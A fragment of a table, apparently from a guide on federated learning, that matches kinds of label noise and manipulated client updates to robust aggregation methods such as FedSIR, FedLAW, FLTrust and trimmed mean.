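| Up to about half the labels wrong at each noisy client | Any, if clean clients cover every class | Similar or moderately different | None | FedSIR, keeping all clients |
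| A similar share of wrong labels everywhere | All | Any | None | Symmetric cross-entropy, then FedRG |
| One wrong rule shared by several clients | A minority with a known upper limit | Similar or moderately different | None | FedLAW if all clients join every round, otherwise the median |
| One wrong rule shared by several clients | Half or more | Any | None | No method is reliable; collect trusted samples |
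| One wrong rule shared by several clients | Half or more | Any | Covers all classes and unusual clients | FLTrust, or discrepancy weights for linear models |
| Manipulated updates | A minority | Similar | None | Trimmed mean or median |
| Manipulated updates | A minority or about half | Different | Covers all classes and unusual clients | FLTrust |
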